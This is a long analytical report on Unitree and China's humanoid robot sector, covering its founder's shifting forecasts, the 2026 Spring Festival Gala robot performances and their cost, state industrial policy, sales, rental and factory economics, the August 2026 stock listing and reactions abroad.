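In August 2025, the Unitree founder's test for robotics' "ChatGPT moment" was whether a humanoid could hand a bottle of water to the right person in a large group, in a place it didn't know. He expected this within one to five years, according to Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025). In November he set a much harder test, in which the robot should carry out about 80 percent of the spoken or written tasks people give it in an unfamiliar setting. He said anyone who achieved that "next year or the year after" would lead the world, according to City News Service's *Unitree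 Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence* (2025). By April 2026 he was predicting the moment would come in two to three years, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026).

On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, he widened the range to two or three years at best and five or even ten at worst. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, presented this as a sobering message for investors. RTHK (2026) quoted a more hopeful line from the same speech, "We are marching towards a 'ChatGPT moment'". The two reports are compatible, since that moment could still be years away.

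In one year, Wang's earliest date moved from 2026 to 2028 and his latest from 2030 to 2036. Some of this delay comes from the harder test, which involves hundreds of household tasks instead of just handing over a bottle. His estimate of three to five years for large-scale use, from around the time of the gala, is a separate forecast, because a factory could use thousands of robots that each repeat one job and can't do housework.

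Wang also said in August that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task. Their movements could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". Unitree was working on a system in which AI tests a robot's control code and scores the results, with people helping to improve it.

Figure's 56 percent covers only three kinds of chore, all chosen by the company, so it isn't directly comparable to Wang's 80 percent. His stricter standard, 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places, is a better measure of the gap. If Figure spread its trials evenly, each home had 14, and a robot needed 12 successes to reach 80 percent. With a 56 percent chance of success on every trial, it would do that in about 2 percent of homes. The real share is probably higher, because some homes are easier than others, but it is unlikely to be anywhere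 near 80 percent.

But progress is fast. The 2025 winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge had a partial score of 0.260 on 50 tasks, and a year later the runner-up reached 0.615 on 100. That result and Figure's both came out after Wang's August speech. The early end of his range now looks realistic for common chores such as tidying and folding. A robot that can do most of what a resident asks for will probably take longer, because no company can collect demonstrations of every request in advance.

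## The gala as a display of Chinese industrial policy

Humanoid robots still struggled with housework, but they featured prominently in the first three acts of the 2026 gala, according to BusinessWorld. Their makers wanted the exposure, and the Chinese government had already picked their industry as a source of future growth. Consultant Georg Stieler told Reuters that the gala differs from similar events abroad in "the directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle".

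### How a company reaches the stage

China Media Group vets the companies and decides who performs, but it does not appear to have published its criteria. The four robot makers announced their deals in January 2026: MagicLab on the 23rd, Galbot on the 25th, Unitree on the 26th and Noetix on the 29th. The announcements began the publicity, but the selection came earlier, since Unitree had been working on Wu BOT since November. During rehearsals, a staff member at one of the companies told Caixin that the team was working around the clock on adjustments and code changes.

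The broadcaster could give several competitors a title each because the titles differed slightly. Unitree became a "robot partner", according to TechNode's *Unitree named robot partner for 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026), while Galbot was the partner for "embodied large-model" robots and Noetix the partner for humanoids. The titles also have commercial value. According to an AI-generated summary of Caixin's report, UBTECH and Unitree had paid no direct fee for earlier appearances, but they faced limits on using the gala's titles or trademark in their advertising.

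The broadcaster also had a financial interest in two of the companies. Its media investment fund took part in Noetix's funding round of almost 300 million yuan in October 2025 and in Galbot's round of over $300 million that December. The fund stood to gain if the gala made the companies more valuable, though this doesn't show that either got its place because of the investment.

### What the deals cost

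Press reports often put the price of a place in the gala at about 100 million yuan (some $14 million), but they disagree on the figure. No company or broadcaster appears to have published a contract.

| Report | Stage act | Advertising or product placement |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin's summary, 10 February | over 100 million yuan, possibly part of it in shares | 16.99 to 59.99 million yuan |
| Sixth Tone, 16 February | 60 to 100 million yuan | 17 to 44 million yuan |

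Sixth Tone's *China's Robot Makers Pay Millions for Spring Festival Gala Stage* (2026) attributes its figures to unnamed Chinese media. In both reports, the large sum is for a place on stage, and advertising is priced separately. Neither specifies whether the sum covers the robots, the staff or the months of preparation.

According to the AI-generated summary of Caixin's *At China's Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026), published the day after the show, each of the four companies spent over 100 million yuan. The summary also wrongly dates the gala to 2024, so it is poor evidence of what any one company paid.

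Unitree's accounts allow a rough check. In its prospectus of May 2026, the company reported that promotion at the gala and elsewhere had added a "relatively large" amount to its selling costs in the first quarter, but gave no sum. Revenue was 172 million yuan higher than a year earlier. At the company's 2025 gross margin of about 60 percent, that should have added 103 million yuan to profit. Instead, operating profit fell by 59 million, and higher research spending explains only 38 million of the difference:

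103 + 59 − 38 = 124 million yuan of other extra costs

If the margin had fallen to 50 percent, the remainder would be about 82 million yuan. The remainder also has to cover items such as extra salaries and other advertising. A fee of 60 to 100 million yuan is therefore plausible for Unitree, but a much larger one would be hard to fit within the remainder unless the company paid partly in shares or recorded some of the cost in another quarter.

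Even 60 million yuan is a lot for Unitree, which spent 145 million on research in all of 2025. UBTECH, which had appeared in four galas, skipped the 2026 one because of the cost and said it would rather spend the money on research. AgiBot also stayed out, for a similar reason, and streamed its own variety show a week before the gala. Kang Yu of Shoucheng Holdings, which has invested in Unitree and Noetix, agreed that the price was high but argued that a young industry needs visibility to win the trust of partners and consumers.

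### What the other three companies showed

Galbot's robot did household chores in a short film. Noetix's robots appeared in a comedy skit with the actress Cai Ming, who had played a clumsy robot at the gala 30 years earlier. One was a copy of Cai that the company built in 30 days, with 32 motors for its facial expressions. According to Xinhua, the story ultimately favored human warmth.

MagicLab's humanoids performed in the opening act and did what Xinhua calls a "Thomas 360 degree", presumably the gymnastics move in which the legs circle while the hands support the body. Six of them later danced with pop singers, and the company's robot dogs performed dressed as pandas.

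### Robots at the gala since 2016

In 2016, the Shenzhen company UBTECH brought 540 of its small Alpha humanoids to the gala. According to CGTN (2026), they were impressive as a group, but each could do only basic synchronized moves. Unitree followed with its robot ox in 2021 and, in 2025, its dancing H1s, which needed people to help them off the stage.

The gala had a tradition of displaying technology, including drones and the space programme. Its commercials had also changed with the economy, from bicycles and liquor to home appliances and internet services. The robot acts of 2026 combined technology display with advertising, since private companies were promoting their products in an industry the state wanted to build.

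### Embodied intelligence in official policy

Embodied intelligence became a national priority in several steps, most of which came before the 2026 gala deals.

| Date | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | industry ministry | guidelines for a large-scale humanoid industry by 2027, with support for robot "brains" and "cerebellums" |
| 2024 | seven ministries | guidelines on "future industries" |
| 2024 | Zhejiang, Unitree's home province | a plan for a core humanoid industry worth 20 billion yuan by 2027 |
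| March 2025 | central government | first mention of embodied intelligence in the annual work report |
| October 2025 | Communist Party's Central Committee | recommendations for the 2026–2030 plan, with embodied intelligence among the new sources of growth |

The policy can't have started with the Yang BOT dance, because the first three entries are older, though the 2025 work report came only weeks after the performance. The October recommendations listed embodied intelligence with quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. They also called for a mechanism to increase investment in such industries and share the risk.

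Local governments set their own goals. Xinhua's *中国人形机器人产业“加速跑”* (2025) reports that Beijing named humanoids among 20 future industries to develop and announced plans for the World Humanoid Robot Games, while Guangdong, Sichuan and Shanxi promised to support embodied intelligence. Hangzhou's humanoid plan runs from 2024 to 2029.

The 20 billion yuan in Zhejiang's plan is a target for the industry's size, not money promised to companies. Unitree's prospectus lists 5.6 million yuan in government grants for the first quarter of 2026, about 1.3 percent of revenue and at most a tenth of the reported price of a gala act. The figure excludes grants closely tied to normal business, so total support may be higher.

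State investors matter more to Unitree than grants. By the end of 2024, before the H1s danced at the gala, a Beijing robotics fund, the state-backed China Internet Investment Fund and a fund from Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district together held about 7 percent of the company. When Unitree sold shares to the public in August 2026, the national social security fund and the investment arms of three state companies in oil, electricity and telecoms bought about 549 million yuan of stock, according to figures in China Securities Journal (2026). Unlike a subsidy, these investments can make or lose money for the investors.

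### Ageing and factory work

The government hopes that automation will raise productivity enough to offset the pressures of an ageing workforce. Its 2023 "Robot+" plan promotes robots in manufacturing, health care and care for the elderly. Many kinds of machine could serve these goals, including robot arms and wheeled carriers. The tech analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that humanoids combine China's strengths in AI, hardware supply and manufacturing, and are the form that the public and officials understand most easily. This helps explain why humanoids got so much stage time, but it does not show that they are the best machines for the work.

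Humanoid robots still have a negligible effect on China's labour shortage. Morgan Stanley projected sales of 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026. China has more than 700 million workers, so even if each robot replaced one worker, they would replace about one in 25,000.

Unitree's prospectus also shows that its products were far from meeting the policy's goals. The company was testing its general AI models for understanding and carrying out tasks in places such as its own factory, but had not yet deployed them in its robots on a large scale. It listed research, education and cultural performances among the main uses of its humanoids. Wu BOT therefore resembled what some customers already used the robots for, but had little in common with nursing or assembly work.

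### Do companies on the stage gain orders, investors and access?

Stieler told Reuters that an appearance at the gala brings a company "tangible rewards": orders from the state, interest from investors and easier entry to markets. Unitree's success after Yang BOT is the main evidence for this. But the company might have succeeded without the show, because the broadcaster, officials and investors may all favour a company for the same reasons, such as good robots and a place in a priority industry.

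Unitree founder Wang Xingxing met Xi Jinping in February 2025, weeks after the company's robots danced at that year's gala. They met at a high-profile symposium with technology entrepreneurs, the first of its kind since 2018. The gala may have helped Wang get an invitation. But Xi met five founders of robotics startups within about a year, and Unitree is the only robot maker CGTN names in its account of the 2025 gala, so most of the five probably met him without having performed there. Xi also met four founders each from the electric vehicle and semiconductor industries, which suggests that he chose founders more because they worked in priority industries than because they had appeared on television.

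The claim about government orders has the least public evidence. Sixth Tone mentions Chinese media reports that Unitree's state-linked orders increased in the year after the dance, but gives no number or value. Universities and research institutes were already among Unitree's main customers, and many of those in China are public, so some of these orders may have been ordinary laboratory purchases. Testing the claim would require comparing procurement records for Unitree and similar companies that did not perform at the gala, not just listing the contracts Unitree won after January 2025.

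Unitree's sales at home and abroad are a better test, because most foreign customers don't watch the gala. The figures below come from the company's prospectus and cover its main business.

| Revenue | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside China | 216 million yuan | 732 million yuan | 3.4-fold |
| In China | 172 million yuan | 944 million yuan | 5.5-fold |

If sales in China had grown only as fast as sales abroad, they would have reached about 581 million yuan. Actual sales were 363 million yuan higher, which roughly reflects conditions specific to the Chinese market that year, including the gala, government policy and a craze for renting robots. The gala's share is unknown. Clips of the dance also spread abroad, so the comparison could miss some of the gala's effect. Still, sales abroad more than tripled, which suggests that Unitree would have had a very good year without the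 show.

The timing of the funding rounds is mostly evidence against Stieler's claim about investors. Unitree raised 885 million yuan from investors in 2024, before its humanoids had appeared at the gala, and 695 million in 2025. Noetix and Galbot also completed large rounds in the months before their 2026 acts. Anticipation of the gala might have helped with the last of these rounds, but the performance itself could not have. Galbot later announced a further 2.5 billion yuan, apparently in new funding, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). That fits Stieler's claim, but Galbot had just been valued at $3 billion and would have had good prospects anyway.

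Companies that stayed away from the gala still reached investors and customers. According to the same article, Leju and DEEP Robotics had their listing applications accepted, and AgiBot was buying control of a listed company. AgiBot shipped more than 5,100 humanoids in 2025, almost as many as Unitree.

The gala's effect on public attention is much easier to show. Newsgd's *Chinese humanoid robots gallop towards consumer market* (2026) reports that searches for robots on one shopping site rose by more than 300 percent in the first two hours of the broadcast. Little else could have caused such a jump that evening. Stieler is therefore right about attention and probably partly right about sales in China, but there is little evidence that the gala itself gives companies access to officials and investors.

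### Propaganda, advertising, education or a deadline

The gala has an obvious political use. Xinhua connected the robots with "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. Liu, the Fudan researcher, called the performance a "strategic public event" that signals China's plans for the industry. The broadcaster could also present industrial policy as a matter of national pride by combining a martial arts tradition with new machines.

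However, advertising seems to explain the companies' participation better than a simple government order does. UBTECH and AgiBot, two of China's largest humanoid makers, declined to perform because of the price. CGTN itself described the show as a "high-stakes product launch", and Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) called it a "super roadshow" for companies preparing to sell shares. Companies also pay to reach huge television audiences outside China. Unitree's prospectus lists the 2023 Super Bowl among its earlier appearances.

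China Media Group also has a programme that can serve industrial policy more directly than the gala, by introducing AI entrepreneurs to investors and local governments. At an event it hosted with Hangzhou's government in August 2026, participants signed 36 investment agreements worth 1.23 billion yuan, and 13 companies announced plans to open operations in the city, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). Those deals are much easier to connect to a broadcast than Unitree's orders are to its gala performance.

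The gala had mixed results as public education. It showed hundreds of millions of people what a humanoid looks like and how well it can move. Liu also saw it as a social experiment that brought out anxiety about life with robots. But viewers learned little about which abilities were rehearsed, and CGTN made this even less clear by describing the robots as autonomous machines rather than "puppets".

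CGTN also called the live show a "stress test", with some justification. The broadcast date could not move, and a fall would have been very public. Within about three months, Unitree had to get new hands, faster running and precise positioning to work together. The company later used the same group control system at the Temple of Heaven, so at least part of the work was useful after the show. But the task matters as much as the deadline. A live broadcast in which robots had to clear tables set by strangers would have pushed engineers to work on the problems that keep humanoids out of homes.

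### The bubble warning and what followed

In November 2025, while Unitree was starting work on Wu BOT, a spokesperson for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned that the industry's rapid expansion had to be balanced against the risk of overheating. The spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid companies, about half of them startups or newcomers from other industries. The fear is of a bubble, in which investors pay for many similar robots before enough customers have a use for them.

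Robots still appeared at the gala three months after the warning, and state investors bought Unitree shares in August. These decisions may be consistent with the warning, because a government can support the strongest companies while discouraging imitators. But a prime-time show with four robot makers was poorly suited to cooling the market.

Investors remained enthusiastic about robotics. On 26 May, after the Shanghai exchange announced a date to review Unitree's listing application, shares in several other companies in the robot business rose by 10 to 18 percent, although the news did not concern those companies' own sales, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026).

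Unitree's growth was slowing. Revenue had more than quadrupled in 2025, but it rose by 68 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and the company's forecast for the first half implied growth of only 20 to 34 percent in the second quarter. Growth rates are harder to sustain as sales rise, which explains part of the slowdown, but Unitree also wrote in the prospectus that excitement about the industry was easing and that weaker demand for rented robots could lead to a price war among manufacturers. These figures make Li's warning look reasonable, though they don't show that a bubble had burst, since sales were still growing.

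## Sales and paid work after the gala

Unitree's sales can grow for a while even if its humanoids do little factory work or housework, because most buyers want them for research. During the listing review, the company told the Shanghai Stock Exchange who had bought its humanoids in the first nine months of 2025. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) gives the three shares in the table, and eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public* gives the same figure for the largest. The amounts in yuan are these shares of the 595 million yuan in total humanoid revenue reported in Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*.

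| Buyers | Share of humanoid revenue | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6% | 438 million yuan |
| Commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays | 17.4% | 104 million yuan |
| Industry | 9.0% | 54 million yuan |

eWeek puts the average price of a Unitree humanoid in 2025 at 167,600 yuan (about $25,000). At that price, the industrial revenue corresponds to about 320 robots in nine months, across all countries and industries.

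Researchers have a real use for G1s. The OmniXtreme and Extreme-RGMT experiments used them, and so did the team that raced one around a running track. But a laboratory may need only a few robots, whereas a carmaker that found them useful could order hundreds.

Unitree's customers do not seem to have changed much since the gala. In October 2026, Caixin reported that Unitree's robots were still used mainly for commercial shows and research and were not doing production work on a large scale.

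The average price was 593,400 yuan in 2023, so it fell by more than 70 percent in two years, though no single model necessarily became that much cheaper. Unitree's humanoid revenue in 2023 was only 2.97 million yuan, according to its prospectus, or five robots at that price. They must have been full-size H1s, since the smaller, cheaper G1 came out in 2024.

Robot dogs remain a large part of the business. Unitree sold more than 33,000 of them from 2023 to 2025, and revenue from them tripled in 2025 to 698 million yuan. Their uses, such as inspecting power equipment and helping firefighters, are also more established than those of humanoids.

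### Revenue and profit in 2026

Unitree's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 1,152 million yuan, above the top of the company's forecast range, which had implied a marked slowdown in the second quarter. Growth picked up again in the third quarter. The table combines figures from the prospectus and the third-quarter results.

| Quarter | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
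| First | 251 million yuan | 423 million yuan | 68% |
| Second | 525 million yuan | 729 million yuan | 39% |
| Third | 392 million yuan | 665 million yuan | 70% |

These figures show no obvious jump in revenue after the gala, which took place in the middle of the first quarter. Revenue rose 72 percent from the first quarter to the second, compared with 109 percent between the same quarters a year earlier. The 70 percent growth in the third quarter also overstates the improvement, because the third quarter of 2025 was weak.

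Net profit, by contrast, fell 17 percent from a year earlier to 112.7 million yuan in the third quarter, according to Yicai's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%* (2026). Net profit for the first nine months rose 271 percent, but only because a one-off charge for employee shares had depressed the 2025 figure. Excluding one-off items, it fell 19 percent.

One of the two main causes was a lower gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. It fell from 58.4 to 50.6 percent over the first three quarters, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Lower prices or a shift to cheaper models could explain this. More expensive parts may also have contributed, since Unitree had reported in its prospectus that memory chip prices had risen steeply.

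The other cause was research, which cost 127 million yuan in the third quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025. Yicai attributes the increase mainly to AI models, computing power, a larger research team and new products. Unitree is now paying to develop the robot's "brain", which its gala robots did not need. In the prospectus, the company admitted that it had put relatively little of its earlier research into the "brain" and most of it into the body and "cerebellum".

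### Orders, shipments and sales

Forecasts for humanoids are hard to compare because they count different things. An order is a customer's commitment to buy, and a shipment is a robot that leaves the maker. The maker records a sale later, at a point that depends on the contract. Unitree counts a standard robot as sold when a customer in China signs for it, but a robot shipped to an agent who sells on commission doesn't count as sold until the agent finds a buyer.

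| Figure | What it counts | Where and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000, from the research firm Omdia | shipments by all makers | worldwide, 2025 | an estimate of a completed year |
| 10,000 to 20,000, from Wang Xingxing | shipments by Unitree | worldwide, 2026 | lower end within reach |
| 28,000, from Morgan Stanley | sales by all makers | China, 2026 | open until the year's figures appear |

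None of the three figures measures orders. Wang's and Morgan Stanley's figures also cover different territories, which matters because Unitree earned 44 percent of its main revenue abroad in 2025. If it shipped 15,000 humanoids in 2026 and exported the same share of them, about 8,400 would stay in China, or 30 percent of Morgan Stanley's total.

Even the figures for 2025 are inconsistent. EHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics files for IPO on Shanghai stock market* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped over 5,500 robots and had more than 32 percent of the world humanoid market. But 5,500 is 42 percent of Omdia's world total of 13,000. Either the 32 percent share comes from a lower estimate of Unitree's shipments, about 4,200, or it assumes a world total of about 17,000. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, since Unitree's 5,500 leaves out robots with two arms on a wheeled base, which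 other counts may include.

The year 2026 is not over, but Unitree's revenue gives a rough idea of whether Wang's forecast is realistic. Suppose that the fourth quarter brings in as much as the third and that humanoids account for 55 percent of revenue, slightly more than in 2025:

(1,817 + 665) × 0.55 ≈ 1,365 million yuan

This works out at about 137,000 yuan per robot for 10,000 robots, or about 68,000 for 20,000. The average in 2025 was about 158,000 yuan, calculated by dividing humanoid revenue by 5,500 shipments. Unitree could therefore reach 10,000 with a moderate fall in its average price, but reaching 20,000 would require an average price less than half that of 2025 or an exceptional fourth quarter.

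Wang's October estimate of how many G1s Unitree had built is too rough to test his forecast, because it covers more than two years and leaves out other models.

Unitree also lost its narrow lead over AgiBot despite performing at the gala. Yicai reports that the research firms IDC and Smart Analytics Global both put AgiBot ahead in the first half of 2026. The market seems to be growing for more than one company.

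Unitree's prospectus cites a much more optimistic long-term forecast from the Chinese consultancy GGII, which expects humanoid sales of 605,700 worldwide in 2030, including 271,200 in China. To reach that total from Omdia's figure of 13,000, sales would have to more than double every year for five years. GGII also forecasts a market worth $15 billion, or about $25,000 per robot, close to Unitree's average price in 2025. The forecast therefore assumes that customers will find uses for nearly fifty times as many humanoids without a large drop in price.

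Production capacity is another number that people can mistake for demand. Tesla has started small-scale trial production of its Optimus Gen-3 humanoid and plans capacity for one million a year, according to 陈 (2026). That plan is based on what Tesla hopes to sell rather than on confirmed orders.

### Shows and rental

Unitree earned almost twice as much humanoid revenue from demonstrations and displays as from industry. Its prospectus lists Wu BOT and the 2025 dance under "innovative applications" in a table of achievements. This classification is self-serving, but it has some basis, since entertainment is one of the few humanoid jobs customers already pay for.

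Shows suit today's humanoids because a choreographer sets the moves in advance and a short act needs only one battery charge. Engineers can copy a trained routine to any number of robots, while every new human dancer has to learn it. Audiences also pay to see a robot, so it doesn't have to dance better than a person. Humanoids have performed at concerts, and in September 2026 they appeared on the American TV contest *America's Got Talent*.

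Many organizers need a robot for only one day, so renting makes more sense than buying. For the rental company, the business depends almost entirely on the day rate. Suppose it buys a humanoid at Unitree's average price of 167,600 yuan and spends 1,000 yuan per booking on an operator and transport. The robot then earns back its price after

number of bookings = 167,600 / (day rate − 1,000)

The day rates in this table are chosen for illustration and are not market prices.

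| Day rate | Bookings needed | Time at 8 bookings a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 yuan | 19 | just over 2 months |
| 5,000 yuan | 42 | about 5 months |
| 2,000 yuan | 168 | 21 months |

When a robot rents for 10,000 yuan a day, almost anyone with some capital would want to buy one and rent it out. The maker's sales rise sharply, but the new robots compete for the same weddings, shop openings and company parties, and the day rate falls. At 2,000 yuan a day, a robot takes nine times as long to pay for itself, because the operator and the van cost the same as before. It may be out of date by then, so rental companies stop buying.

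Unitree counts a sale when a rental company takes the robot, whether or not customers then book it, so rental demand can make a manufacturer's growth look more durable than it is. This is one reason to take seriously Unitree's warning that weaker rental demand could set off a price war.

Injuries at ordinary shows suggest that organizers should hire a second person to keep spectators out of reach, which might raise the cost per booking to 1,500 yuan. At a day rate of 2,000 yuan, the robot would then need 335 bookings to earn back its price instead of 168.

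### Factories, warehouses, shops and reception desks

Unitree lists State Grid (electricity), PetroChina and Sinopec (oil), Baowu (steel), Amazon and BASF (chemicals) among the companies that have tried its robots. The Chinese wording describes these as trials to validate the robots, and the list does not separate humanoids from robot dogs. It also omits details an employer would want to know, including the task, the number of robots, their working hours, their speed compared with a person's and how often someone had to step in.

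Analysts cited by 陈 also described most current orders as purchases for validation. If a company buys three humanoids to test whether they can move boxes, the sale adds to the maker's revenue even if the robots fail. A second, larger order from the same company would be much better evidence that they can do the work.

Unitree's own factory is a good place to look for useful work because the engineers are on site and the company doesn't have to persuade a customer. Its AI tests there were still a pilot in 2026. In the period covered by its prospectus, Unitree had not yet done large-scale training in factories or large-scale collection of real-world data.

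Unitree relies mainly on outside workers to assemble its robots, and its spending on this labour rose from 19 million yuan in 2024 to 68 million in 2025. Few companies could get humanoids more cheaply or repair them more easily, so Unitree would have good reason to use its own robots for assembly if they could already do the work for less than people.

Unitree wrote in its prospectus that human workers, conventional industrial robots and other automated equipment offer better value than humanoids in many industrial settings. In the short to medium term, it expects humanoids to work mainly in research, education, performance and services such as reception, and only later in factories and homes.

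Even in shops and at reception desks, legged robots face strong competition from wheeled ones. Unitree says a humanoid upper body on wheels moves more efficiently on flat floors, runs longer and costs less. It thinks logistics, guiding visitors and reception are likely to be early uses for these machines. Guiding visitors is also easier than warehouse work, because a robot can be useful by following a fixed route and answering questions, without picking anything up.

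Humanoids rarely did industrial work outside China either, and the whole industry was still at the trial stage. The American companies Figure and Agility Robotics, which build humanoids for factories and warehouses, each shipped about 150 robots in 2025, according to Unitree's prospectus, though neither company had confirmed the figures. Unitree's industrial sales of roughly 320 humanoids in nine months were therefore not low for the time.

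### What an hour of robot work costs

A low price is Unitree's best-known advantage, but it matters less in a factory than it might seem. A useful measure is the cost of getting as much done as one person does in an hour:

cost = (purchase + repairs + electricity + supervision, all per hour) / speed compared with a person

Take a humanoid at the 2025 average price of 167,600 yuan and make these assumptions:

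- It lasts three years and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, which makes 6,000 hours.
- Repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year.
- It uses 210 watts, the average implied by the G1's battery, at 1 yuan per kilowatt-hour.
- One attendant, who costs 40 yuan an hour, looks after four robots.
- It works half as fast as a person who also costs 40 yuan an hour.

The purchase then costs 27.9 yuan per hour, repairs 8.4, electricity 0.2 and supervision 10:

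(27.9 + 8.4 + 0.2 + 10) / 0.5 ≈ 93 yuan

The robot is more than twice as expensive as the worker. The next table changes some of the assumptions and keeps the rest.

| Change | Cost of one person-hour of work |
|---|---|
| None | 93 yuan |
| The robot costs half as much | 57 yuan |
| It works 16 hours a day | 57 yuan |
| Every robot needs its own attendant | 153 yuan |
| The robot is free, but needs its own attendant | 80 yuan |
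| It works 16 hours a day at 80% of a person's speed, with one attendant for 20 robots | 25 yuan |

As the fifth row shows, even a free robot would cost twice as much as the worker if it needed constant supervision and worked at half speed. The last row shows why investors are interested anyway. A robot at the same price becomes clearly cheaper than a person once it needs little help and works long hours.

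These assumptions are generous in some ways. The calculation leaves out damaged goods and spare batteries, although a G1 needs about four battery charges for an eight-hour shift. It also leaves out the cost of setting up a new task, which could be considerable because Unitree's robots still need retraining for each one. If the training cost 100,000 yuan for a job that ten robots then did for a year, it would add 5 yuan per robot-hour, or 10 yuan per person-hour of work at half speed. With only one robot, it would add 100 yuan per person-hour.

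A robot can make money in shows even when it can't in a factory, because an organizer may pay 5,000 yuan for a ten-minute act, while a factory would compare the robot's cost with that of a worker at 40 yuan an hour.

### The stock market debut

On 19 August 2026, Unitree listed on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. The exchange had approved its application in 73 days, a record according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Unitree sold about 40.4 million new shares, a tenth of the total after the sale, at 150.80 yuan each. It raised about 6.1 billion yuan (some $900 million), compared with the 4.2 billion it had originally sought.

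The issue price was already high, valuing Unitree at 103 times its 2025 profit excluding one-off items and almost 36 times its 2025 revenue, according to the official pricing notice in China Securities Journal. The shares reached 1,100 yuan on their first day of trading. The table lists later prices from Yicai and the market value at each price, calculated from Unitree's 404 million shares.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the whole company |
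|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 yuan | 61 billion yuan |
| 19 August, highest price | 1,100 yuan | 445 billion yuan |
| 15 October, lowest price | 404.03 yuan | 163 billion yuan |
| 29 October, midday | 666 yuan | 269 billion yuan |

Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the first-day gain as 460 percent, which implies a price of about 845 yuan, so the shares had probably come down from their peak by the close. They fell by about 19 percent the next day, when Wang said that the "ChatGPT moment" could be as much as ten years away. His speech may have contributed, but the shares could have fallen after such a jump without it. Large first-day gains are common in China because regulators tend to keep issue prices low to protect investors.

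### What the valuation measures

On 26 October, Unitree's stock market value was 465 times its profit over the previous year, compared with an average of 38.5 times for makers of general equipment. At the same share price, Unitree's profit would have to grow twelvefold to bring it down to that average. Share prices reflect both expected earnings and what buyers expect others to pay later, so investors were paying mostly for work that humanoids might do one day.

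The share price also depended on a small part of the company, since Unitree sold only a tenth of its shares to new investors and some of those went to state funds and other large buyers. When many people compete for so few shares, they can push the price up until it values the whole company at far more than most investors would pay for it.

Unitree's shares fell 63 percent between August and mid-October, then rose 65 percent in the following two weeks. The usefulness of its robots did not change that much. On 26 October, Unitree warned of abnormal trading because its shares had gained over 30 percent more than the market in three trading days. Those three days probably included 22 October, when the H2-X fell in Hangzhou. If so, one of the sharpest rises in Unitree's shares happened despite the best-known failure of one of its robots that autumn.

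The valuation does show that investors are willing to finance the company, and this funding can affect how useful its robots become. Unitree plans to spend about 2 billion yuan of the proceeds on AI models for robots, roughly fourteen times its 2025 research budget. Another 1.1 billion is for research on robot bodies, 445 million for new products and 624 million for a factory.

The customer figures will be a reliable sign of whether the money has produced a robot worth employing before the share price is. The strongest sign would be an industrial share well above 9 percent, along with repeat orders from companies that have already tried the robots.

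## Reactions abroad and security concerns

Unitree earns much of its revenue outside China, so foreign opinion of its robots affects its business. Clips of Wu BOT spread quickly on social media abroad, and viewers drew very different conclusions from them.

### Admiration, alarm and doubt

Admirers mostly compared the act with the 2025 handkerchief dance. Daily Dot collected posts from X, including one by @TansuYegen saying that the robots had "evolved from robots to 'humans'" in just one year. Another user, Li Zexin, posted the same sentence, so some of the praise was copied. @Tristan0x wrote that robots that "could barely wave a handkerchief" a year earlier could now do backflips and swing nunchucks. These posts overstate a year's progress, because part of the difference came from the switch to the smaller G1.

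Gizmodo praised the act partly by contrasting it with Tesla's Optimus humanoid, which was better known at the time for videos of its failures. This compares Unitree's most rehearsed performance with Optimus's worst moments. Gizmodo also acknowledged that a Unitree robot had once scattered pieces of omelette around a YouTuber's kitchen.

Other viewers were frightened. "Arrival of the Terminator is closer than you think," wrote @DrEricDing, who stressed that the footage was not AI-generated. Some saw no point in the robots. @EveryoneHasOne4 wanted one that vacuums, mops and cleans the bathtub instead of dancing. @rksal01 asked whether people would still have work once robots had human skills. These last two complaints can't both apply to the same robot, because one that can only perform a routine won't replace a cleaner.

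### Calls for industrial policy at home

Zhang (2026), a researcher on China at the University of Technology Sydney, called the show "a prime-time industrial signal". She thought the presence of four humanoid makers mattered more than the choreography. She argued that Australia needed clearer safety and liability rules for autonomous machines, checks on suppliers before robots enter hospitals or ports, and more local production of key parts. She recommended that Australia focus on specialized robots for mining, farming and aged care rather than copy China's humanoids. Her argument applies even if every move on stage was scripted, because it is based on China's ability to build robots cheaply and in large numbers.

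In the United States, people making the same argument also complained about lost opportunities. Reporting for Reuters in August 2026, Martina traced the design of Unitree's robot dogs to research funded by the US military. In 2016, a University of Pennsylvania team removed heavy central gearboxes and put the motors in the robot's legs, which made the legs better at sensing the ground. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built on this work and in 2019 presented the Mini Cheetah, a robot dog that could do backflips. Ben Katz, who helped develop it, said the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to the Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter".

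Unitree broke no rules by using this research, which the Americans had published openly. Wang Xingxing cited the MIT lab's work in his 2016 thesis and called it pioneering. Katz had decided not to manufacture his motors because he thought nobody would buy them. Within six months of publishing his thesis, he found Chinese copies for sale online. Joao Ramos, who worked at the same lab, said Unitree had copied the Mini Cheetah's shape and structure but had done the "proper engineering" needed for mass production.

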